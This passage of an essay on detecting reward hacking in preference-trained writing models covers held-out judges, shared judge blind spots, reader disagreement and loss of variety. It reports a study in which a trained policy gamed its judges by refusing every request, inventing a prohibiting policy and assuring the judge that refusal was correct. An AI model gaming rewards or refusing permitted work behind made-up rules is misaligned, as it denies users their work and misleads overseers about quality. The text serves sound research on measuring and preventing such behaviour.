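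The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be rambling or subtly false. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain a model on rubrics with more criteria about what to avoid.

The researchers also tried a check that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric visible, and they measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores, and it showed when the models trained with the weak judge had stopped improving. The check takes little compute and can help decide when to stop training, but it presumably can't detect what the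 rubric omits, since it only measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric.

A held-out judge can miss the same faults as the training judge. In Yang and colleagues' test, both judges marked the answers against the physicians' rubrics, so neither could penalize a fault that the physicians hadn't listed. A rubric for a ghost story might award points for dialogue, sensory detail and a twist, and a policy could include all three in a story that readers find dull. At least one held-out judge should therefore choose between the stories without seeing the rubric.

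In medicine, part of that preference depends on facts, because an answer with the wrong dose is worse whether or not the rubric mentions doses. An overall preference about fiction is usually a matter of taste.

### Two judges with different tastes

Suppose two judges both score a story higher for coherence. The training judge also adds a point for each unit of whimsy, while the held-out judge subtracts one.

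| Step | Coherence | Whimsy | Training judge | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 300 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

Both scores rise until step 100, because coherence increases faster than whimsy. After that, whimsy increases faster, so the training judge's score keeps rising and the held-out judge's score falls, just as in the medical experiment. Yet neither judge is wrong. If the developer had trained on the restrained judge and held out the whimsical one, the whimsical judge's score might have fallen instead.

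The argument about fixed bias doesn't help here, because a difference in taste grows with the amount of whimsy in the text. In CHERRL, the researchers knew which judge was at fault because they had planted the fault. In medicine, a reader can check whether the answer makes the required claim. With whimsy there is nothing comparable to check, so the divergence shows that the judges disagree more about the new stories than about the old ones, but not that either judge is wrong.

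How often judges of fiction disagree depends on where their preferences come from. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on stories from r/WritingPrompts, where people post stories and vote on them. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as better. To make the comparison fairer, they used only pairs in which the winner was posted later, and so had less time to collect votes, and they balanced the pairs so that longer stories didn't win more often. On 2,480 new pairs, their best reward models picked the winner 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose language model they tried.

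These percentages measure how often each judge agreed with Reddit's voters, not how often the judges agreed with each other. The reward model disagreed with the voters on 22% of the pairs and Claude on 27%. If Claude's 27% included all of the reward model's 22%, the two judges disagreed with each other on only 5% of the pairs, and a held-out judge adds little. If the two sets didn't overlap, the judges disagreed on 49% before any training began. A developer should therefore measure directly how often the two judges disagree, and use the rate on outputs from before training as the baseline.

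The 78% also applies only to stories people wrote and posted on one Reddit forum. Fein and colleagues also had language models write new stories, then showed human readers the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Readers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. On five other sets of writing comparisons, made up largely of edited drafts and AI-generated text, the reward model's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The people who made those comparisons may have had different tastes from Reddit's voters, or the reward model may be less accurate on unfamiliar text, and we can't tell which from these figures.

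In the experiment that produced the "galactic" stories, Baldo and colleagues used one of these reward models as the training judge and a language model, GLM 5.2, as the held-out judge. GLM 5.2 scored 96 stories on the 22 criteria of a creative-writing benchmark. The held-out score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8, while the reward model's score kept rising. With their penalties for suspicious habits, the held-out score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. But GLM 5.2 had also proposed the penalties, so it may have scored stories that avoided those habits especially highly.

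The researchers checked for this problem in their counselling task by having two other models rate the same conversations, and all three judges' scores declined. Only GLM 5.2 judged the stories. The decline in its scores might reflect a real loss of quality, or GLM 5.2 might rate sentimental epilogues lower than Reddit's voters do. It scored each story separately, so its scores couldn't reflect the repetition of "galactic" across nearly all of them. That repetition is stronger evidence of a fault than the drop of about four points, since few readers want a story about outer space for every prompt.

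A developer can hold out several judges with different tastes and treat each as an acceptable standard. If all their scores fall, no single taste can explain the drop. If only the restrained judge's score falls, the developer has learned that one kind of reader would mind the new style. Likewise, in the goblin case, a held-out judge that marked down the later answers might have done so only because it favored less playful prose, particularly if it hadn't been given the Nerdy instructions.

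Applying the removal test to the suspected feature is more reliable than asking a judge why its score fell, because the judge's explanation may be wrong. In *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026), a language model praised the vocabulary of literary passages, yet simplifying the vocabulary lowered their scores by only about 0.4 points out of 10, compared with 2.8 for simplifying their structure.

### Mistakes that both judges share

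If both judges have the same weakness, the policy can exploit it and both scores will rise. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a severe case. The researchers used a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, both as the held-out judge and to supply the labels for training several smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies on the smaller judges.

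With training judges that scored without reasoning first, the held-out score followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With judges that reasoned first, the held-out score kept rising, and it rose much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. By the definition at the start of this section, the policies trained with the reasoning judges weren't reward hacking.

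The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of them, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. In every output, it refused the request, invented a policy prohibiting the request, and assured the judge that refusing was correct. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to warn against such tricks didn't help.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from an older Google model, the small model scored 89.6%. It beat several much stronger models, even though it would have refused a user's request for a story. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two judges may be less independent than they look. The other two policies that the researchers trained this way scored lower on the benchmark.

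The smaller judges may have learned the weakness from the large one. Those that led to this result had first been trained to copy its written reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained judges on its scores alone. At the smaller of two sizes, the scores-only judge agreed with the large judge almost as closely as the one that had copied its reasoning (85.1 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But policies trained with the scores-only judge showed the ordinary rise and fall. Copying the reasoning seems to have passed on something that the agreement figures don't measure.

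Judges can also share weaknesses in how they rate prose. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reports experiments by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich. Heilig took three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, and rewrote them many times with words for body parts, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He then asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of each version out of ten. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the models consistently gave higher ratings to near-nonsense such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", even when they reasoned before answering.

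Heilig warned that such preferences could pass from one model to the next, because companies increasingly use models to judge each other. If GPT-5 were the training judge and GPT-5.4 the held-out judge, both might approve as the policy filled its stories with existential voids.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge replied that it isn't clear people are so different, since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots. The readers who told Lincoln Michel that sentences needn't mean anything are some evidence for this. But a held-out judge can have blind spots as long as they differ from the training judge's, so people are useful if their mistakes differ from the models'. They won't always differ. The hurried readers whose choices trained a reward model, for instance, probably share many of its mistakes.

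A judge might also favour whatever its own training taught it to write. Training a language model to be an assistant tends to make its prose more predictable. If the same training also made it prefer predictable prose, most available judges would favour a policy that was becoming duller. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of small models write short stories at each stage of their training and judge pairs of stories by the other family.

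The trained models' stories became more predictable. Surprise per word fragment, measured with an untrained model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% in one family and 24% to 25% in the other. But when judges were asked which of two stories was better, no judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data don't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. This shared weakness therefore seems small, at least in models of this size. The study used only ten prompts. It also doesn't rule out that judges favour stories from their own family, because no judge read any.

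The same judges had more obvious problems. The researchers tested whether each could tell a story from the same words in random order. Every judge chose the real story at least 88% of the time when asked which text was better. But when asked which was more creative, the trained judges did no better than chance, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. It may have been rating how unusual the text was. None of the judges could reliably tell when a story answered a different prompt, even when asked which text was better. A judge with that weakness might not detect the problem if every prompt led to a story about a galactic empire.

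### Choosing the held-out judge

The held-out judge should come from a different developer than the training judge, and neither should have been trained on the other's scores or reasoning. Several held-out judges are better than one, provided they differ from each other. Three versions of the same model may agree because they make the same mistake.

Before using a judge, the developer should check that it prefers a story to the same words in random order, to a polite refusal, to a good story written for another prompt, and to ornate nonsense. The checks should use the exact wording of the real test, since replacing "better" with "more creative" was enough to ruin some judges. The developer should show each pair in both orders and include some pairs that differ only in length. New examples are best for these checks. After Heilig published an earlier experiment, GPT began to call some of his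 test phrases a "literary experiment", which made him suspect that OpenAI had trained it to recognise them.

The judge should also agree with the audience the developer has named, on the kind of text the policy writes. Famous passages are a poor choice because a judge may recognise the author. The model in Moëll's study named the author or the work for four out of five literary classics. High agreement on a small sample can also mislead. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge of software until it agreed with people on 80% of a small set of cases, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set.

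Whether the held-out judges should be experts or ordinary readers depends on whom the writing is for. Either way, the developer should set the judge's standard before training, along with the list of acceptable standards, and give the judge the same instructions the policy received.

A judge gradually stops being held out as people act on its scores. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that the held-out judge scores highest. The judge's scores were not used in training, but picking the best of many is the simplest kind of optimisation that Gao and colleagues studied, and it can favour versions that exploit the judge's mistakes. The developer should use another judge for the final check.

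The training judge should also be compared with the held-out judge again after it is repaired. In their counselling task, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 examples to the reward model's training data to train it against the habits they had found. The policy then developed mostly different habits that exploited the reward model, and the held-out score again rose and then fell.

| Held-out score while the training judge's score rises | What it supports | What it leaves open |
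|---|---|---|
| Rises about as fast | The gain doesn't depend on a fault peculiar to the training judge | Whether the judges share a fault |
| Rises more slowly | Part of the gain is specific to the training judge | Whether that part is noise or an early exploit |
| Falls for one judge | The outputs are worse by that judge's standard | Whether this is a fault or a difference in taste |
| Falls for several judges with different tastes | The outputs are worse by all of those standards | Whether the judges share a bias against the new style |

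When both scores rise together, the result is stronger evidence against reward hacking if the judges have little in common. It still doesn't show that the writing is good, since both judges can give high scores to a style that most of the audience dislikes. It also can't rule out a trick that works on both judges, so someone should read a random sample of the outputs too. One output would have been enough to catch the model that refused every request, but rarer faults require a larger sample. If a fault appears in 5% of outputs, reading 20 gives a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and reading 60 gives a 95% chance.

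## Using disagreement among readers

When a held-out judge's score falls, the developer often can't tell whether the writing got worse or the held-out judge and the training judge have different tastes. Another approach is to measure how tastes differ. The developer shows many readers the same pairs of outputs and records how they split. Training counts as reward hacking if it raised the score by ignoring or overriding that split. This definition needs no true reward, because the number of readers who prefer a story is a fact even if neither story is really better.

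The definition has three versions. In *overclaimed agreement*, the training judge predicts more agreement than readers show, and the error grows during training. In *group loss*, the score rises because the outputs please one group of readers more, while another group likes them less. In *lost variety*, the outputs converge on one style although readers' tastes differ.

### A hundred readers and two stories

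Suppose a developer trains a model to write ghost stories. The training judge predicts that 95% of readers will prefer a story in the new style to one in the old style. The developer shows both stories to 100 readers, and 58 prefer the new one.

| Readers | Prefer the new story | Prefer the old story | Share for the new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 experts | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| 70 lay readers | 52 | 18 | 74% |
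| All 100 | 58 | 42 | 58% |

The standard error of the 58% is √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. The judge's prediction is 37 points too high, which is more than seven standard errors, so chance in which readers were recruited is a very unlikely explanation. But the judge may have been just as overconfident before training, in which case the policy hasn't necessarily exploited it. The developer should therefore run the same comparison on pairs from the untrained model. If the judge predicted 70% for those pairs and 66% of readers agreed, the error grew from 4 points to 37, and this version counts the change as a hack. One pair of stories could be unusual, so a real test would average over many pairs.

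To look for group loss, the developer compares the two groups. The share of experts who chose the new story is 54 points below the share of lay readers who did, with a standard error of about 9. The new style is therefore a hack by the experts' standard and an improvement by the lay readers'. The overall majority depends on the mix of readers, and the old story would have won if experts had made up more than about 45% of the panel. As with the list of acceptable standards, the developer should choose the groups before seeing the results, because 100 readers can be divided in so many ways that some group will nearly always seem to have lost. The choices also don't show how strong the readers' preferences are. The 24 experts who chose the old story may have found the new one slightly weaker, or they may have found it unreadable.

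Comparing a single pair of outputs can't show lost variety, which is a property of many outputs. Suppose that half of the model's stories were in the old style before training and 5% are now. The 42 readers who prefer the old style will rarely get it. If the model can't tell readers apart, always writing in the new style would satisfy 58% of them. Matching the readers' split, with 58% of stories in the new style and 42% in the old, would satisfy only 51% on average (0.58 × 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.42). Variety helps when readers can choose. If everyone sees one draft in each style, all 100 can have the one they prefer.

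### How a reward model loses the minority

A reward model usually gives each response a score r and predicts people's choices between two responses with the Bradley–Terry formula:

share who prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A prediction of 95% corresponds to a score difference of 2.94, and a prediction of 58% to a difference of 0.32, so the formula can represent a close result. But with only one number for each response, it can't distinguish 100 people who are nearly indifferent from 58 who love the new story and 42 who hate it.

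The reward model's input also leaves out who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from that input. In its example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention it less, which benefits most users slightly and seriously harms those who need the money. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 20 points each. The average user gains 3.2 points, yet four out of five comparisons go against mentioning it.

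Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if a reward model learns from unlimited such choices between randomly chosen pairs, it ranks responses by *Borda count*, which is also a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average share of people who prefer it to another response. This ranking can differ from majority rule. Suppose that, of 100 readers, 58 rank whimsical stories first, mixed ones second and restrained ones last, while the other 42 rank mixed stories first, restrained ones second and whimsical ones last.

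| Style | Against whimsical | Against mixed | Against restrained | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whimsical | – | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Mixed | 42% | – | 100% | 71% |
| Restrained | 42% | 0% | – | 21% |

The mixed style gets the highest score because everybody prefers it to the restrained style, although most readers like the whimsical style best. If the developer had left restrained stories out of the comparisons, the whimsical style would have come first. The 58 readers could also make the whimsical style win by pretending to like mixed stories least, which would lower the mixed style's Borda count to 42%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate responses may have a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

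Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a choice doesn't show how strongly the person feels.

Their alternative, *distributional preference learning*, predicts a range of scores for each response. In one form, the model learns a mean and a variance. A large variance suggests that people would score the response very differently. For a whole dataset, they calculate

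r² = variance of the mean scores ÷ (variance of the mean scores + average variance within responses)

A low r² means that much of the variation comes from information the model doesn't have. One test used choices from raters who had been asked for either the more helpful or the more harmless response. With mean-and-variance models, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness choices alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected a real division without labels showing which instruction each rater had followed. But careless raters would also lower r², and a developer needs other evidence to tell which is the cause.

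### Carelessness or different preferences

Developers often treat disagreement as noise and keep only the majority's choice. To study the disagreement this discards, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two large datasets of responses to user requests. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses, and they disagreed about which was better in 39% of cases. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response, and they disagreed about which was better in 24% of pairs. These figures exclude pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference.

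The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request with several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One pair of responses, 356 and 53 words long, addressed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Another pair gave recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Careful people could easily disagree about either pair. A plausible cause of disagreement isn't always the real one, though, and the researchers agreed only moderately about which causes applied, with a kappa of about 0.58. When a request has several readings, disagreement about the responses comes from unclear instructions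 rather than taste.

Standard judges don't detect these divisions. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a judge on MultiPref, it chose a winner for 73.1% of the pairs people agreed on and 73.8% of the pairs they were divided on. They also tested whether a small difference in reward could identify strongly divided pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every individual choice. Models that predicted a range of scores did clearly better, reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but they would still miss many of the divisions.

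In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Reward models and language-model judges followed the average human rating less closely where people disagreed, and also where the responses were of similar quality. I give the second result less weight as evidence against the judges, because small errors in the average ratings matter more when those averages are close together, so even an excellent judge would show a weaker correlation.

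Carelessness can explain some disagreement, but readers in the ghost-story example would have to be very careless for the judge's prediction to be right. If 95% of them really preferred the new story but only 58% chose it, they must have picked the wrong story about 41% of the time. Asked again a few weeks later, such readers would repeat their own choices only about 52% of the time, while readers with settled tastes would nearly always repeat them. A developer can therefore test for carelessness by asking the same people twice. Random mistakes also can't explain why 20% of experts and 74% of lay readers chose the new story, because they would move both groups towards 50%.

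Readers can also disagree because they hold different beliefs about a text. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) asked 144 students in Tokyo to rate haiku and guess whether a person or an AI had written each one. The ratings were more closely associated with the students' guesses than with the true authors. Students may have rated a poem lower because they thought an AI wrote it, or guessed that an AI wrote it because they disliked it. If their guesses affected their ratings, two readers with the same taste could disagree because they guessed differently. A developer can reduce this problem by disclosing the text's author to all the readers.

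### Experts and lay readers

Researchers have found a division close to the one in the ghost-story example. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading US graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and three AI models from 2024 wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Both groups then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and the writers never judged their own passages. For a second round, the researchers trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and these versions wrote the AI passages.

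The table covers the question of which passage was better written. The shares in the first row are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| AI passages from | Experts choosing AI | Kappa among experts | Lay readers choosing AI | Kappa among lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models given instructions and samples | about 27% | 0.41 | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Models trained on one author's works | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |

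In the first round, a majority of experts preferred what a majority of lay readers rejected. Pooling the choices would mostly reveal the lay readers' preference, because there were far more of them. Real datasets are likely to have the same imbalance, since experts cost more. In this study, experts earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour.

The lay readers favoured the AI passages overall but hardly agreed about individual pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected this because general readers have diverse tastes. Carelessness would also lower agreement, but the readers had to explain every choice in two or three sentences, which makes random clicking less likely. The experts may have agreed partly because they recognised a style that writing programmes teach, since the human passages came from their own group.

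In the second round, both groups preferred the AI passages and chose AI more often than in the first round, with a larger increase among experts than lay readers. Replacing the first kind of AI passage with the second would therefore not be a case of group loss. The second round also shows that experts and lay readers needn't stay divided. Neither round tested what happens when a developer trains a model on readers' choices, so the study shows that the groups differ but not that preference training exploits the difference.

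A larger panel wouldn't have removed the division. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. With so many readers, the random error in that figure is tiny, but 46% still preferred the human text, and some of the disagreements between the two groups may be faultless.

### When outputs converge

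Showing that variety has been lost requires evidence from many outputs. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with similar responses scoring near 1. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

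Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these figures are less striking than they look. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request will be similar just because they share a subject. Metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief express different ideas, yet such pairs often score above 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs for the same request in one of the original experiments, so some of the effect remains.

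A simple count of ideas is easier to interpret. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, as did 90.2% of those in the original researchers' data. Both shares are high, but people have compared time to a river for thousands of years, and nobody knows how often they would do so when given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers. Even a good human comparison would measure only how much writers vary. Establishing lost variety as defined here would also require knowing whether readers want other metaphors.

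Preference training can narrow a model's outputs even if the judge is accurate. Developers usually train the policy to raise its score while penalising it for moving away from the base model. The best policy under that objective follows

probability of an output ∝ base model's probability × e^(score ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the base model is equally likely to write in the old style or the new one, and the judge correctly predicts that 58% of readers prefer the new style. If β is 1, the trained policy writes in the new style 58% of the time. If β is 0.1, it does so 96% of the time. A judge can therefore pass the test for overclaimed agreement while training still removes most of the variety.

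Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, identified a further cause, which they call *typicality bias*. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct, and tested whether the raters found the more predictable response more helpful. They did, by a statistically clear margin, whichever of two base models measured predictability. If α is the weight that raters give to predictability, the formula becomes

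probability of an output ∝ (base model's probability)^(1 + α ÷ β) × e^(true score ÷ β)

Suppose three endings to a story are equally good, and the base model writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α ÷ β is 2, each probability is cubed and rescaled to add up to 100%, so the trained model writes the endings 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. The bias has broken the tie in favor of the most common ending, although no reader thought it was really better.

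Other research points to preference training as the source of the lost variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which studies why AI stories keep using names such as Elara and Elias, cites earlier work in which training on example texts preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can leave a model's output more varied than the texts it is meant to match. Models can often still produce the lost alternatives. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking a model for several responses with their probabilities made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time.

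Image generators are a particularly clear case because anyone can compare the images. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a method called Flow-GRPO to train image generators to score higher on PickScore, a model of people's preferences between images. As training continued, the images became less varied. When asked for a photo of a cute young woman, the trained generator kept producing nearly the same face and expression from nearly the same angle.

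PickScore rates each image separately, so the hundredth copy of a face scores as well as the first. Liu and colleagues describe what follows with an equation:

growth in a style's share = its current share × (its average score − the average score of all outputs)

A style that scores slightly above average becomes more common until it displaces the others, even if the difference in score is too small for most people to notice. The equation has no penalty for moving away from the base model. The Flow-GRPO runs also left out the penalty, because it slowed the rise in scores. With it, the images would probably have stayed more varied.

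Liu and colleagues then added a bonus for images unlike most others made for the same request, and a stronger restraint on the early steps of image generation, which largely determine the composition. On one generator, a measure of visible differences between images rose from 0.128 to 0.152, and the average PickScore rose slightly, from 0.881 to 0.884. The extra sameness of the Flow-GRPO images had therefore brought no benefit, even in PickScore, the score used in training.

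People may also judge a set of images differently from a single one. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) compared Flow-GRPO with another method of preserving variety. Twenty volunteers made 100 comparisons between sets of images. They judged the more varied set better overall in 64% of them, but chose it for image quality slightly less often than the Flow-GRPO set (38% compared with 43%). The study is small, and its participants were students and researchers who knew the technology, but it suggests that a judge who sees one output at a time will miss something people care about.

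Similarly, a user who enjoys one goblin may not want the same creature in every explanation.

### Works that divide readers

A definition based on disagreement could favour bland writing, depending on how the developer uses the disagreement. Plenty of admired books have readers who can't stand them, and an inoffensive story would divide readers less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest one use that is open to this objection. Training can use a score near the bottom of the predicted range instead of the average, which penalises responses that some people would rate very badly. This improved safety. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the cautious version. The same rule could be a mistake in fiction. Suppose readers' scores for one story average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, and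 their scores for another average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest 1% fall below about 2.3 for the first story and 4.8 for the second. The cautious rule would therefore reject the story that readers like more on average, because a few of them strongly dislike it.

None of the three versions requires the developer to penalise disagreement among readers. A judge that predicts 58% for a story that 58% of readers prefer hasn't overclaimed, however strongly the readers disagree. Group loss covers only changes caused by training, so a story that experts have always disliked doesn't count against the model. And a policy that writes only inoffensive stories for readers with strong and different tastes has lost variety. The developer should therefore penalise errors in the predicted split among readers, not the split itself.

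### Faults that most readers share

Agreement can also be misleading, because human readers can share a weakness just as language-model judges can. If 95 of the 100 readers had preferred the new story, the judge's prediction would have been exactly right, but all 95 might have been skimming or might have rewarded the same superficial effect.

*BA-DPO* (2026) tested whether preference training picks up such shared tendencies in length and formatting, using 30,847 judgements by 227 people from MultiPref, which records who made each choice. Ordinary preference training absorbed the raters' common leaning in every model tested, and an adjusted method removed most of it. However, someone has to name the feature before the adjustment can be made, and making it presupposes that the leaning is a bias. Whether a leaning is a bias is also in question for typicality. Raters preferred the more predictable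 of equally correct responses, but a predictable response may also be clearer, in which case the preference isn't a mistake.

When one group of readers all let a fault pass, recruiting a different kind of reader can expose it through disagreement. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the experts marked down passages that an automatic detector flagged as AI writing, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After the researchers trained the models on single authors, clichés no longer contributed measurably. The lay readers didn't mark down the flagged passages in either round, and their choices don't show whether they overlooked the clichés or didn't mind them.

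## Asking what readers would prefer under other conditions

To find out whether the lay readers overlooked the clichés or didn't mind them, a researcher could ask them again under different conditions, for instance after they have read twenty more passages of the same kind.

This suggests another definition, in which an output hacks the reward if readers approve of it now but would stop approving if their situation changed in a specified way. A *counterfactual preference* is what they would prefer after that change. The training judge records or predicts what people say under one set of conditions, often a quick look at a single output, so training can produce writing that pleases people only under those conditions.

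The definition has to specify which change in conditions counts, because almost any approval would disappear under some change. A reader who loves a ghost story at midnight may find it silly at breakfast. Three changes seem relevant to reward hacking, and each needs a different experiment: the reader sees more of the same writing, learns something about it, or is no longer influenced by the system that wrote it.

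### Longer exposure

Readers may well like showy phrases in AI fiction at first and then come to like them less. *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2025), a post by the blogger nostalgebraist, examines stories by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Scott Alexander discussed the post on the blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. Nostalgebraist complained that R1 fills its stories with "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg for flashy turns of style that impress a reader at once. In one story a jar of laughter shatters, and the laughter pools on the floorboards "like liquid amber". Many of the phrases follow a formula that joins something abstract to something one can see or touch. Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, listed the most common of these habits, and one of the two remarked that anyone who has read about ten of R1's stories can recognise the style on sight.

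Alexander suspects that people with little training rated R1's attempts at fiction, and that a small model heavily optimized for their approval learned a few easy tricks. Words like "echo" and "whisper" sound literary briefly, until the reader notices that the sentence is empty. This is a guess about R1's training, but Alexander's general theory doesn't depend on it. The theory is that bad taste is the overuse of easy effects that nearly everyone likes at first but that people with long experience of the form find irritating.

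If so, one could identify a superficial effect by tracking how much people like it as they see more of it. Studies usually find that repetition makes people like things more, which psychologists call the *mere exposure effect*. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting briefly showed students Impressionist paintings, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often as the famous ones. These students then preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who hadn't seen any of them.

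In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (2013), Meskin, Moore and colleagues described a different result for paintings that critics despise. Over seven weeks of classes, 57 students saw works by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". Some paintings appeared more often than others. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), the students then rated all 60 images on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it, while their ratings of Millais didn't change significantly. Meskin compared the Kinkades to a badly made ale, which may seem acceptable at the first sip but undrinkable after a few glasses.

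Meskin and colleagues propose repeated exposure as a rough test of whether a work is bad. But their experiment used only two painters, so something else about Kinkade could explain the result. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes an older theory that people learn simple images faster and so may tire of them sooner. A fall in liking might then reflect simplicity, which isn't always a fault. When planning follow-up experiments, the researchers considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as examples of bad art, but dropped them because they had come to like them. If researchers choose the "bad" works by whether exposure makes people like them less, their experiments will tend to confirm the test.

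The procedure for collecting ratings also affects them. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* suggests that earlier studies disagree because ratings tend to fall when people judge the same images repeatedly, and to rise when people see the images repeatedly before judging them. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, however, inexperienced viewers came to like challenging portraits more after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after merely becoming familiar with them.

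A developer could randomly assign people to read one, ten or fifty ghost stories in the new style, or fifty in the old style. Everyone would then choose between two stories they hadn't read, one in each style. Suppose 30% of readers choose the new style after fifty new-style stories, and 75% choose it after fifty old-style ones. Readers have then tired of whichever style they just read, which is no evidence against the new style in particular. If instead only 35% choose it after fifty old-style stories, reading many ghost stories in either style seems to have turned people against the new style, as Alexander's theory would predict.

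The developer also has to follow up with the people who quit. If 100 people start, 40 quit, and 30 of the remaining 60 choose the new style, the result looks like an even split. But if the 40 quit because they couldn't stand the new style, only 30% of the original group prefer it.

Comparing people who already read a lot with people who don't would be easier, but it may be a poor substitute. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, found no statistically significant link between readers' habits and the texts they preferred. This counts slightly against the idea that well-read people see through AI fiction, but someone can read a great deal and still have rarely come across images like "jars of laughter".

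### Why trust the jaded reader?

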